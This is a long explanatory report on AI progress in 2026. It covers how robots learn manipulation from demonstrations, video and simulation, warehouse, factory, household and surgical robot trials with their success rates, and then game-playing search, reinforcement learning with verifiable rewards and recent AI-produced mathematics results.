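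The robot learns different things from the two stages. Careful demonstrations show a quick, consistent method but, like recordings of good drivers, include few recoveries from mistakes. The broad recordings are messier and include many recoveries. In tests on new tasks, the pretrained π0 sometimes did twice as well as the same design trained from scratch, and pretraining generally helped more on tasks that resembled the earlier data. Each result came from only ten trials, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

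A model trained to imitate people also copies their slowness and errors. Reinforcement learning from the robot's own attempts can improve on the demonstrations. In one common method, a second network learns to estimate from camera images how close the robot is to finishing, and movements that raise the estimate earn a reward. This is harder outside a simulator, where each attempt takes time, someone has to reset the task afterwards, for example by crumpling a folded shirt, and a bad attempt may break something.

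Physical Intelligence used reinforcement learning to train specialist versions of a model called π*0.6 to make espresso, build boxes and fold laundry. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) then trained a single model partly on recordings of those specialists. This model matched the specialists on every task without further fine-tuning, and folded more laundry and built more boxes per hour than they did.

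Their training data included clumsy demonstrations and outright failures, and each recording was labelled with its duration, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot is working, the team asks for quality 5, no mistakes and a fast pace. On a laundry task, models trained without these labels could get worse as the team added poorer recordings, while models trained with the labels kept improving. Labelling therefore lets developers use data they would previously have thrown away.

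### Simulation, predicted video and film of people

Collecting an hour of teleoperated data takes at least an hour of a person's and a robot's time, so developers look for less time-consuming sources. Whether robots have too little data to improve quickly is a separate debate, but each alternative has a fairly clear strength and weakness.

Robots can practise without limit in a simulator. *Introducing Helix 02*, from the Californian humanoid-robot maker Figure, describes how the company trained the software that keeps its robots balanced. More than 200,000 simulated robots practised in parallel, under randomly varied conditions so that the software would not rely on one exact version of the physics. If each simulation ran at normal speed, they would accumulate about 23 years of practice every hour. The trained software replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Walking suits simulation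 because the physics of rigid limbs on a floor is well understood. Simulators are less accurate about how cloth bunches up or how a plug catches on the rim of a socket, so skills learned in simulation may fail on the real object.

A *world model* predicts what will happen next, often in the form of images or video. Rivière and Denain report that the robot maker 1X derives its robots' movements from a model that generates video. Ai and colleagues use a world model to generate pictures of what the robot's cameras should show a few seconds later, and π0.7 works out movements that lead there. In one test, they asked a robot to move food from the microwave to the fridge, although their recordings showed only food being moved the other way. The generated pictures were critical to success, and they helped because the image model had learned from a vast range of web data. However, a picture does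 not specify how hard to squeeze, so a grip that looks right may slip.

Videos of people add variety because they show people handling real objects in places where no robot has been. Figure pays people to record chores and other work through an app. According to Figure's *Introducing Index*, users upload 30 minutes of video every second. At that rate, the uploads match the length of π0's robot data in under six hours, though Figure then discards unusable and repetitive clips. Every 1,000 hours of the resulting dataset, Index, contains 373 tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 environments.

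But film does not record motor commands, and people's hands move differently from a robot's gripper. Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) found that film began to help only after a model had trained on enough different scenes, tasks and robots. Adding film then nearly doubled performance in situations that appeared only in the film. This suggests that film can extend a large collection of robot data but can't easily replace it.

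*EgoScale* (2026) tested the effect of using more training video, with up to 20,854 hours of footage of people and estimates of their movements. The model's prediction error fell steadily with each doubling of the footage, and lower error was associated with better results on real robots. Pretraining on the footage raised a robot hand's average success rate by 54% compared with no pretraining. The training still included a smaller set of matched human and robot data to link people's movements to those the robot could make.

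Robots need less help of this kind to learn to get around. Figure's *Project Go-Big* reports that a humanoid learned to walk through cluttered homes to places such as the kitchen table only from videos of people, without any robot demonstrations. This is consistent with small errors mattering less when moving around than when handling objects.

### Trials with unfamiliar objects and homes

Rivière and Denain advise against assuming *transfer* (success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data) unless a test explicitly shows it. A video of a robot folding one towel on one table doesn't show whether it can fold other towels or work on other tables.

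In one of the most careful comparisons, *A careful examination of large behavior models for multitask dexterous manipulation*, researchers at the Toyota Research Institute pretrained a model on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations covering many tasks. They then fine-tuned it and compared it with models that had each learned a single task. They ran the trials in random order, and the people running them did not know which model was controlling the robot. This matters because someone who hopes one model will do better may set out its objects a little more helpfully.

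According to Rivière and Denain's summary, the pretrained model matched or beat the specialists on nearly all tasks in 1,800 real and more than 47,000 simulated trials. This is strong evidence that broad training gives a better start. However, the pretrained model also had task-specific training, so the experiment doesn't show that a robot can do a new job without being taught. The experiment also took place at robot workstations, so it didn't test the model in people's homes.

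Physical Intelligence built *π0.5* (2025) to do household tasks in unfamiliar homes. The company argued that the biggest challenge in robotics is doing even simple tasks in new places, more than agility or dexterity. It trained the model on demonstrations collected from mobile robots in about 104 homes, along with data from other robots and the web, and tested it in kitchens and bedrooms that were not in the training data. Given a general instruction such as "clean the kitchen", π0.5 first predicts the next small step in words, perhaps "pick up the plate", and then predicts the movements needed to do it.

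π0.5 performed better in new homes as the number of training homes grew. When trained on all 104, it did nearly as well as a model that had also trained in the test homes, so little of the remaining failure came from the homes being unfamiliar. Physical Intelligence acknowledged that π0.5 did not always succeed on its first attempt. The scores gave credit for partly finished jobs, and the robot had practised the same kinds of chores elsewhere.

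Figure set a stricter standard when it tested Helix 2.5, a model for its humanoids, and published the results on 17 September 2026. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), says the company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Figure had collected no data in these homes, and it kept the test toys, towels and bedding out of its task-specific training. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that evaluators worked blind and failed any run in which a person had to step in for safety. Tasks also had time limits, such as three minutes per towel.

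The experiment compared two versions of the model for each chore. They had the same design and the same task-specific data, but only one had first trained on Index. PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026) gives the counts from Figure's chart:

| Chore | What counted as success | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | All four folded and in the basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
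| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 in the basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making a bed | Both pillows and both duvet corners in place, duvet smooth | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| Total | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text rounds the first total to 9% and describes the improvement as more than sixfold. Scoring whole chores makes both the failures and the improvement look larger than they would for single objects. If each of 14 toys were a separate attempt with the same chance of success, a 40% success rate for the room would imply about 94% per toy, and a 5% rate would imply about 81%. The better robot would then leave about one toy on the floor on average. Many owners might accept that, but the stricter whole-chore standard is probably right for a bed or a stack of towels in a hotel.

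The design gives good evidence that Index caused the improvement, because nothing else differed between the two versions. It doesn't show that film beats other kinds of pretraining, since the weaker version had no pretraining at all, whereas Figure's previous model, Helix 02, had started from a vision-language model. Figure checked the task-specific data for repeated objects, but similar toys or towels may have appeared in Index. The company ran the test itself, in homes that were all in one region, and included no chores involving liquids, sharp objects or unfamiliar appliances. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, Figure cautioned that general humanoid robotics was not solved.

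Ai and colleagues tested a different kind of transfer, from one robot body to another. π0.7 had learned to fold shirts on small, light arms. The team then had it fold shirts with two larger, heavier industrial arms, for which they had collected no laundry data. It succeeded in 80% of trials. Ten experienced operators, who had also never folded a shirt with those arms, succeeded in 80.6%, though they would presumably have improved with practice. The model also changed its grip, taking hold of the cloth from directly above, whereas operators of the small arms had often tilted the gripper. Such transfer would let companies record demonstrations on cheap robots and use the skill on expensive ones.

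### Whether a robot with a general model is still narrow

For the Helix 2.5 test, Figure fine-tuned the same model separately for toys, towels and beds, and each version did one chore. If a system counts as narrow because of what it can do, rather than which model it runs on, the test involved three narrow systems.

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain found that developers still fine-tuned models to get the best results on the hardest tasks. Physical Intelligence had tested its robots on a set of household challenges, one of which involved using a key. It had collected under nine hours of task-specific data for most of them, and its robots succeeded in about 52% of attempts on average. The robot oriented the key correctly without looking at the keyhole, which suggested to Rivière and Denain that it had learned that particular lock. Nobody had shown that its skill would carry over to other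 locks.

π0.7, published two months later, is harder to classify, because the same model makes espresso, folds laundry and builds boxes with no separate fine-tuning. Much of that skill came from the recordings of specialists, so the narrow training had moved to an earlier stage. It often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training, but only 60–80% of the time on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. Even those figures may flatter it. Ai and colleagues say that their dataset is too large and varied for them to be sure which tasks are really new.

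Whether a robot counts as narrow therefore depends on how reliable it has to be. π0.7 can attempt many kinds of job, but a business that needs it to succeed nine times in ten can rely on it only for the kinds it has trained on. In that sense, most robots that handle objects are still narrow, although one model can now have many narrow skills.

Adding a skill may also be getting easier. π0.7 could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when just told to, but it could when a person talked it through the steps, such as opening the fryer and picking up the potato. Ai and colleagues then trained a model on such instructions to give them in the person's place. On five new tasks, the robot did roughly as well alone as with a human coach, and nobody had to teleoperate it.

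General language models might also take over the coaching. Anthropic found that these models handle objects far better when they direct a vision-language-action model than when they control the robot arm themselves. Their supervision slightly worsens performance on tasks that the vision-language-action model can already do alone, because they sometimes overrule good movements or approve bad ones. On tasks it cannot do alone, supervision by the strongest language models already improves the results.

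## What robots can do in warehouses, factories, homes and operating theatres

Companies already make money from robots that handle objects in warehouses. Factories are mostly still testing them, and few homes have a robot that does more than vacuum or mow the lawn. Surgeons use robots in millions of operations a year, but control nearly all of the robots' movements themselves.

Rivière and Denain rated 14 tasks for Epoch AI in February 2026 on a five-level readiness scale. They counted only robots that sense, decide and act without human control, which excludes most robots now working in factories. For each task, they judged the best robot available, whatever its shape.

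| Level | What robots have shown | Tasks at this level in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Production deployment | Proven economic value in commercial use | Picking and placing varied warehouse items; working underwater |
| Pilot deployment | Real use within a limited area or role | Delivering food; taking a person through a large building |
| Validated in lab | Most of the required abilities, with reasonable reliability, in controlled conditions | Sorting parcels; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
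| Significant limits in lab | Individual skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish; watering plants |
| Early research stage | Only fragments of the task | Cooking simple meals; assembling flat-pack furniture |

The lowest ratings partly reflect demanding definitions. To pass at cooking, a robot had to make a sandwich, a pasta dish and a salad, and then learn similar recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. Robots had grilled meat and made omelettes, but apart from specialised kitchen machines none had made pasta or a salad. In the best attempt at assembling furniture, a robot in Berkeley held planks in place while a person did all the screwing. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 has since cooked a sweet potato in an air fryer after coaching, but that probably wouldn't change the cooking rating.

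### Warehouses

Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, picks items from storage pods and stows them in compartments, adjusting its grip to suit a book or a bag of sweets. It works at close to human speed in an area that people stay out of, and signals for help when it can't handle something. Stretch, from Boston Dynamics, unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do, but an employee must first move it into place. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that reliability in such warehouses is above 99% and possibly as high as 99.9%.

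Those two figures would require very different staffing levels. A robot making 300 picks an hour would need help three times an hour at 99%, but only about once every three hours at 99.9%.

The Robot Report (2026) describes a newer Amazon robot, Blue Jay, that can pick, stow and consolidate 75% of the company's items. That figure measures the range of items the robot can handle, not how reliably it handles them. A robot could be 99.9% reliable on three quarters of the stock and unable to lift the rest. A warehouse can send the remaining quarter to people, but in a home the owner would have to deal with the items the robot can't handle.

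Parcel sorting got a lower rating because Rivière and Denain knew of no robot doing it commercially. The company Figure had filmed a humanoid robot at a conveyor belt for an uncut hour, turning boxes and flattening plastic packages so that a scanner could read the barcodes. Figure claimed 95% accuracy, but the robot took about four times as long as an average worker.

### Factory trials

Most factory trials of humanoids involve loading, carrying or sorting. The table draws on Verdict for Siemens, Maxam's *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory* (2026) for Xiaomi, City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* for Leju, and Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) for PIABOT and Aitu. The AgiBot figures are the company's own claims. None of the four reports names an independent evaluator.

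| Robot | Job | Speed | Success rate | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid's HMND 01, at a Siemens electronics factory in Erlangen | Moving containers | 60 moves an hour, for over 8 hours | Above 90% | No evaluator named |
| AgiBot | Work on a tablet-computer line | 310 units an hour | Above 99.9% | AgiBot |
| Xiaomi, at its car factory | Fitting nuts (March 2026); more stations (July) | – | 90.2% in March, 98% in July | Xiaomi |
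| Leju's Kuavo, at a maker of wheel bearings | Loading parts | 35–40 seconds a part; a person takes 15 | Above 98% | No evaluator named |
| PIABOT's G2, at an electronics maker | Unspecified tasks | 2,283 in 8 hours | No errors | PIABOT |
| Aitu, in garment factories | Separating pieces of one type of fabric | – | 97% | Aitu |

A 90% success rate is low for a factory. At 60 moves an hour, it allows up to six failures, and if a person needs two minutes to fix each one, every hour of robot work requires up to 12 minutes of human work.

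Proving a very high success rate takes a long but feasible test. The 3/n rule for fatal crashes also applies here. After 2,283 tasks without an error, one can be 95% confident that the G2's error rate on that job is below about 0.13%. Demonstrating 99.9% takes about 3,000 tasks in a row without a failure. AgiBot's line would complete that many in under ten hours, so an outsider could check the claim in a couple of shifts. Independent tests of robots are rare partly because someone has to supply the hardware and reset the scene after each attempt, as It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out. A production line already does most of this because it keeps delivering new parts.

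Failures appear to have fallen from about one in ten to one in fifty in four months, according to Xiaomi's figures. The comparison isn't exact because the July tests included more demanding assembly stations, but those should have made the improvement harder to achieve. In November the company released film of two humanoids sorting console covers for an eight-hour shift. It didn't publish how many parts they sorted or their success rate, so the film is better evidence of endurance than of accuracy.

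### Slow robots and long hours

Rivière and Denain found that robots typically take three to ten times as long as people, and argued that longer working hours can make up for this. At 37.5 seconds a part, a Kuavo robot loads 1,920 parts in 20 hours, the same number that a person taking 15 seconds a part loads in eight hours. A robot that works 20 hours a day can therefore take up to 2.5 times as long per part as a person on a single eight-hour shift and still match their output, but one that takes ten times as long does only a quarter of the work.

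The comparison assumes that the parts can wait. If other machines depend on the robot for their next part, a station that takes 37.5 seconds per part slows everything after it, which is presumably why the bearing maker, ZhaoFeng Mechanical, wants to cut the time to 15 seconds. The robot also compares less well in a factory that already runs three shifts, where three people working in turn at that station would load 5,760 parts a day, three times the robot's total.

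So far the robots have worked far fewer hours than that. City News Service reports about 1,000 hours of running time and 60,000 parts after a year, or one part per minute of running time. If the 1,000 hours are the total for all 15 robots, as the number of parts suggests, each robot ran for an average of about 67 hours in the year, which is less than four days at 20 hours a day.

A fixed arm can do the same loading in as little as ten seconds. The argument for a humanoid is that small factories change products often, and a conventional arm can't adapt when the tooling changes. ZhaoFeng's robots handle more than ten types of part. When the robots arrived, they could not hold the parts steadily. They needed about 15,000 practice grasps, and new data to cope with oil stains and changing light.

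The February rating of "significant limits" for cable work now seems too harsh for plugging in one connector at a fixed station, but about right for cabling in general. Rivière and Denain themselves noted that the Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs, and claims 99% reliability at human speed. Those connectors hang on flexible cables, which twist and sag, but the sockets are easy to reach. Nobody had shown a robot connecting cables inside a cramped PC case, and City News Service still counts assembling a car's wiring among the jobs that humanoids won't do for years.

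### Why long chores fail

A household chore can involve many more steps than loading a part. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and one failure ruins the chore, a robot completes all n steps with probability pⁿ. At 98% per step, it would complete a 20-step chore 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). At 99.9% per step, it would do so 98% of the time. To complete the chore nine times in ten, it would need about 99.5% per step.

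A robot is much more likely to finish a task if it can recover from mistakes. If a robot that is 98% reliable at each step detects every failure and can retry once, it fails both attempts at a step only 0.04% of the time and finishes all 20 steps 99.2% of the time. A retry therefore helps more here than cutting the failure rate from one in 50 to one in 1,000. But it only helps when the robot can detect the failure and the damage is reversible, as when it drops a towel rather than a glass.

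Developers are getting closer to the success rates they need on short tasks. Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) reports that a model from the company Generalist reached 99% reliability and can respond to disruptions. At that rate, a robot would complete twenty tasks in a row without a failure only 82% of the time.

### Laundry, kitchens and bedrooms

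Laundry is the household skill that robots are closest to performing in ordinary commercial use. According to Rivière and Denain, a Dyna Robotics robot folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% of its work passed quality checks. In a separate test, it folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, with a 99.4% success rate. Rivière and Denain put its speed at about 60% of a person's. That may be too high, since the robot averaged about one napkin every 100 seconds and most people could presumably fold one in less than a minute.

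Dyna's commercial work consists of simple, uniform items. Mixed laundry is harder. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on items such as jeans, and an inside-out T-shirt took its robot about twenty times as long as a person. Success rates also fall in unfamiliar homes. Figure's Helix 2.5 finished 62% of its four-towel trials in strangers' homes, equivalent to about 89% per towel if each one succeeds or fails independently. Because these trials took place in homes rather than a laboratory, the ratings for laundry and tidying now look slightly low, although nobody was relying on the robot to get the housework done.

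Broader tests give worse results. Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, reports that Stanford's latest AI Index found robots failing about 88% of household tasks. Five months later, Helix 2.5 failed 44% of its trials, but Figure had specifically trained it on the three chores tested, so the difference between the two failure rates doesn't measure progress.

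Rivière and Denain's kitchen-cleaning task required a robot to deal with the dishes, put things away and wipe the surfaces. Figure's humanoid could load a dishwasher, add detergent and start it, but could not handle forks or knives. Physical Intelligence's robots had wiped counters and cleaned a greasy pan, but no robot had done the whole job. In March 2026 Physical Intelligence announced a model with short-term and long-term memory for tasks of more than ten minutes. This removes one obstacle, since a robot cleaning a kitchen has to remember what it has already done. Unfamiliar crockery, dried-on food and a nearly full dishwasher are separate problems.

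### The Robot Olympics

The roboticist Benjie Holson designed the household challenges in which Physical Intelligence's robots turned a key guided only by cameras. He set bronze, silver and gold tasks in each of five events. In IEEE Spectrum's version of the list, the gold task in the fingertip event is to peel an orange without tools, which takes force and precision at once.

Within months, Physical Intelligence had attempted many of these tasks by fine-tuning its existing model. The company's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports success at the gold task in three events: going through a self-closing door, using a key and washing a greasy pan. In the other two events, the robot completed the silver tasks, turning a sock inside out and using a dog-waste bag. It could not complete the gold tasks because of its hardware. The gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve,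 and the robot could peel an orange only with a metal tool, which broke the rules.

The medals record first demonstrations, and the average success rate was only 52%. Average progress through a task was 72%, which implies that failed attempts got about 42% of the way on average. The company also fine-tuned a standard vision-and-language model that had no previous robot training, and that model never completed a task and averaged 9% progress. This is good evidence that earlier robot training was essential.

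### Hidden operators in home robots

1X began taking orders for its household humanoid, NEO, in late 2025 and expected to make its first American deliveries in 2026, according to The Robot Report. How much of the work a remote operator does matters a lot to buyers. NEO's plant-watering demonstration did not appear autonomous to Rivière and Denain, and Understanding AI reports that people were controlling the robots in some of the most impressive humanoid demonstrations. Loki Robotics has run wheeled cleaning robots for eight-hour shifts in offices and on campuses, but says that many unusual situations required a remote operator.

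Teleoperation lets a company sell a robot before its software is ready, and recordings of the sessions can help train that software. However, teleoperation saves little labour unless the robot does most of the chores alone, because every hour of steering takes an hour of an operator's time. It also lets a stranger see inside someone's home.

### Surgery

Most surgical robots are teleoperated too. Surgeons performed about 3.15 million procedures worldwide in 2025 with da Vinci robots, whose arms follow the surgeon's hand movements at a console. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* finds that most commercial systems still have no autonomy.

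*In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026) shows that a general-purpose robot body can hold surgical tools, though not yet very well. The team, from the University of California San Diego, used a humanoid to remove the gallbladders of two live pigs. A surgeon controlled it throughout, for 56 minutes of active operating in the first case and 32 in the second. The team had to position or recalibrate the robot eight times in the first operation and four in the second, and it sometimes overheated. The American College of Surgeons describes one of the operations as the work of two humanoids together, but Liang and colleagues report that the second robot helped only briefly and that a person did most of the assisting. In a standard exercise moving small objects between pegs, surgeons averaged 118 seconds with a da Vinci surgical robot and 560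 with the humanoid.

Robots have done some work autonomously on living people when the target was bone or teeth. *AI-driven perioperative risk stratification and complication management in craniomaxillofacial surgery* describes a dental robot that plans from a scan, tracks small movements of the patient's head, drills the jaw and places the implants. A jaw keeps its shape, so the robot can shift its planned path when the head moves, as a factory arm does when a part has moved. Even with bone, surgeons usually do the drilling themselves. In spinal surgery, most established robots hold a guide while the surgeon drills, according to *Robot-assisted spinal surgery*.

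Like a crumpled towel, soft tissue has no fixed shape, and it also bleeds and moves as the patient breathes. The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot rejoined cut bowel in four live pigs and placed its stitches more consistently than expert surgeons, according to *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*. Its engineers relied on hand-built planning software and markers on the tissue, whereas newer systems learn from demonstrations.

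### The SRT-H gallbladder experiment

The best-known of these is SRT-H, which a team at Johns Hopkins, Stanford and the company Optosurgical trained to do part of a gallbladder removal with a da Vinci robot. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Science Robotics* that it succeeded on all eight gallbladders in the test, which came from dead pigs and which it had not seen before.

The system has two networks. Every three seconds, the first, a planner, processes the latest images from the camera inside the operating area and produces an instruction in words, such as to place the second clip on the left tube. The second network turns the instruction and the camera images into about two seconds of movement. If the planner detects an apparent error, it sends a correction instead, such as "move the left gripper closer to me". In one filmed case, the clipping tool was about to close on both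 tubes, and a correction moved it to the intended one.

To teach such recoveries, the team put the instruments in bad positions and recorded people getting out of them. The dataset, described in *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), contains more than 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders, about 20 hours in all. The work is divided into 17 tasks: grasping the gallbladder, putting three clips on each of two tubes, cutting both tubes, and returning to the starting position after every clip or cut.

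DeepLearning.AI's *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the planner was 97% accurate in predicting the next step but only 70% accurate in predicting the type of correction. The robot could still succeed every time because a wrong instruction lasts only a few seconds before the planner checks again. A second try at a household chore helps in the same way.

"Autonomous" meant that nobody steered or corrected the robot during those 17 tasks. People had already dissected the tissue to expose the tubes, which is a large part of the operation, and they loaded the clips and changed the instruments whenever the robot paused. In the training set-up, a third robot arm held the organ still. Hansen and colleagues excluded about 10% of the organs because of unusual anatomy, such as an artery crossing the bile duct, so the system had no practice with the cases where a surgeon's judgement may matter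 most. The robot was also about 41% slower than an expert surgeon.

Eight successes out of eight is a small sample. A system that succeeds only 69% of the time would get the same result about one time in twenty.

### Learned surgery in live rabbits

A team in Seoul has since tried a learned system on living animals. To train it, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, attached small sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of appendix removal on four rabbits, 135 minutes in total, without using a robot. If the method works for other operations, hospitals could collect training data during routine surgery, most of which surgeons still do by hand.

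Two robot arms then operated on four other rabbits. The surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control and could take it back at any time. In three rabbits, the robot took 15 to 34 seconds to lift the appendix and cut through it with an electrically heated tool. In the fourth, a safety limit stopped an arm before the learned system could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits were alive a week later.

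The surgeon pressed a key to tell the rabbit system which of four phases it was in, so Yee and colleagues do not claim full autonomy. Their software for recognising the phase from video agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing. SRT-H chose its own next step, but it worked on dead tissue, whereas the rabbit system worked on living tissue.

Their other results make it harder to assume that success on dead tissue will carry over to living tissue. Training first on rabbit cadavers reduced the model's prediction error when data from live animals were scarce, but made almost no difference when the team used all its live-animal data. Prediction error was also a poor guide to safety. *EgoScale* had found that robots did better as this error fell. In this team's simulated operations, however, retraining more of the vision network lowered the error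 slightly, but the share of runs in which the robot forced an instrument more than a centimetre out of line with the entry hole rose from 6% to 69%.

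## Superhuman experts where answers can be checked

A robot that learned surgery by trial and error would injure patients, but a program can learn to prove theorems this way without hurting anyone, and another program can catch its mistakes automatically. Many of the superhuman results of 2026 come from fields where such checks exist, mainly mathematics, theoretical computer science and cryptography. The first builders of expert machines instead tried to write down what experts know.

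### Rules from experts

Stanford researchers built MYCIN in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. It contained several hundred if-then rules that they had worked out with specialists. Under one rule, if bacteria were in the blood and had probably entered through the gut, there was some evidence for a particular group of microbes. MYCIN started from possible diagnoses and prompted the doctor for the facts needed to test them. If two rules supported the same conclusion with certainties a and b, it combined them as a + b(1 − a), so 0.7 and 0.4 gave 0.82.

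In a blind comparison published in 1979, specialists gave MYCIN's treatments an acceptability rating of 65%, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of Stanford's medical faculty. But hospitals never adopted it. Doctors had to type answers to a long series of questions, and MYCIN could use only the knowledge in its rules. The computer scientist John McCarthy gave the example of a cholera patient, for whom MYCIN recommended two weeks of an antibiotic. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would die first without fluids.

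A new rule could fix that case, but experts couldn't list everything they knew, and each added rule might interact badly with hundreds of others. Other expert systems had the same problems, and most became too expensive to extend and maintain.

### Learning from the final score

AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, got the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but no advice and no human games. Its neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each legal move, along with an estimate of the result between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win). A search then explores what might happen next. At each position it follows the move with the highest value of

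Q + cP√N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the move's average result so far in the search, P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of times the search has tried the move, and c is a constant. The search therefore favours moves that have done well, but also tries promising moves it has barely examined.

After 800 of these explorations, the search usually gives a better estimate of the best move than the network's initial guess. AlphaZero plays a whole game against itself in this way. Training then adjusts the network to predict the search's move probabilities and the game's result. The next search starts from better guesses and finds better moves, which are used to improve the network further.

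AlphaZero played 1,000 games against the chess engine Stockfish, winning 155, losing six and drawing the rest, while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second. But its method depends on a fixed list of legal moves, an exact simulator and a clear final score. Mathematics has no such list of moves, because the next line of a proof could be almost anything.

### Verifiable rewards

A language model trained on a great deal of mathematics can write plausible next lines of a solution. Reinforcement learning with *verifiable rewards* then trains it on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several attempts at each problem, and each attempt gets a reward of 1 if it passes the check and 0 if it fails.

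The Chinese company DeepSeek published one widely copied version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It compares each attempt with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight attempts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. Training makes the text of the correct attempts slightly more likely and the text of the wrong ones slightly less likely, and it limits how much a single update can change.

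If only one attempt had been correct, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so the model learns more from a rare success. If all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need a steady supply of problems that the model solves only some of the time. DeepSeek trained one model without first showing it any worked reasoning, and the model's score on an American high-school mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%.

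The result depends on how good the check is. Checking only the final answer can reward a lucky guess, and a program may pass every test and still contain a bug. A proof checker is much stricter, because it rejects the whole proof if one step fails.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish full details of how they train their leading models. Their recent results are what one would expect from this method used at large scale, but outsiders can't tell how much came from it and how much from bigger models, longer computation or something else.

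### From a false alarm to hundreds of theorems

In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from the list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found existing papers that the list's maintainer had missed.

Real solutions came seven months later. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* dates the change to May 2026, when an OpenAI model resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how often the same distance can recur among points on a plane. In September OpenAI settled the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* noted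 that this was only the second of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize Problems to be solved.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts in 372 families, all produced by one internal model (*New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi, 2026). OpenAI had tried the model on about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single standard prompt, and each solution took an average of three hours' worth of computing. If each family counts as one solved problem, the model solved about 9% of them. OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts that had no computer-checked proofs.

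*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, October 2026) describes two of the results in theoretical computer science. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which limits how well fast algorithms can approximate the best answer to a hard problem. For example, suppose an organiser wants to divide guests between two rooms and separate as many pairs of enemies as possible. A known fast algorithm always separates at least 87.8% of the maximum. The proof implies that no fast algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless P = NP, which nearly all computer scientists doubt. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the construction in the proof is completely new. The other result, L = BPL, shows that random choices do not let an algorithm with very little memory solve more problems.

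In December 2026 OpenAI announced a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, based on "exotic" spheres. MeteoWeb's *OpenAI scuote la matematica* (2026) explains that stretching and squashing can turn such a shape into an ordinary four-dimensional sphere without tearing it, but never without creating a crease or corner. John Milnor found exotic spheres in seven dimensions in 1956, but the four-dimensional case was still open 70 years later.

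Tests of mathematical skill became outdated just as quickly. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. The best score had been about 5% when the tier was new in July 2025. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish the strongest models from one another.

### The Riemann hypothesis

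The most famous of these results concerns prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, which have no divisors except 1 and themselves. They seem to turn up irregularly, but a smooth formula, the logarithmic integral, estimates how many there are below any given number. For a million, it gives about 78,628, which is 130 more than the true count of 78,498.

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked these errors to the zeta function. For inputs s greater than 1, the function is the sum

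ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and mathematicians have a standard way to extend it to other inputs, including complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The function equals zero at the negative even numbers and at infinitely many other points. Riemann's hypothesis was that all those other points have a real part of exactly ½.

Each of them adds a wave to the error in the prime estimate, and its real part determines how fast the wave grows with x. The wave grows roughly like √x if the real part is ½, and faster if the real part is larger. If the hypothesis holds, the error stays below (√x ln x)/(8π) for every x from 2,657 upwards. At x = 1,000,000, this limit is about 550 and the actual error is 130. Mathematicians had confirmed this pattern as far as they could compute, but they could not rule out much larger errors at higher values of x.

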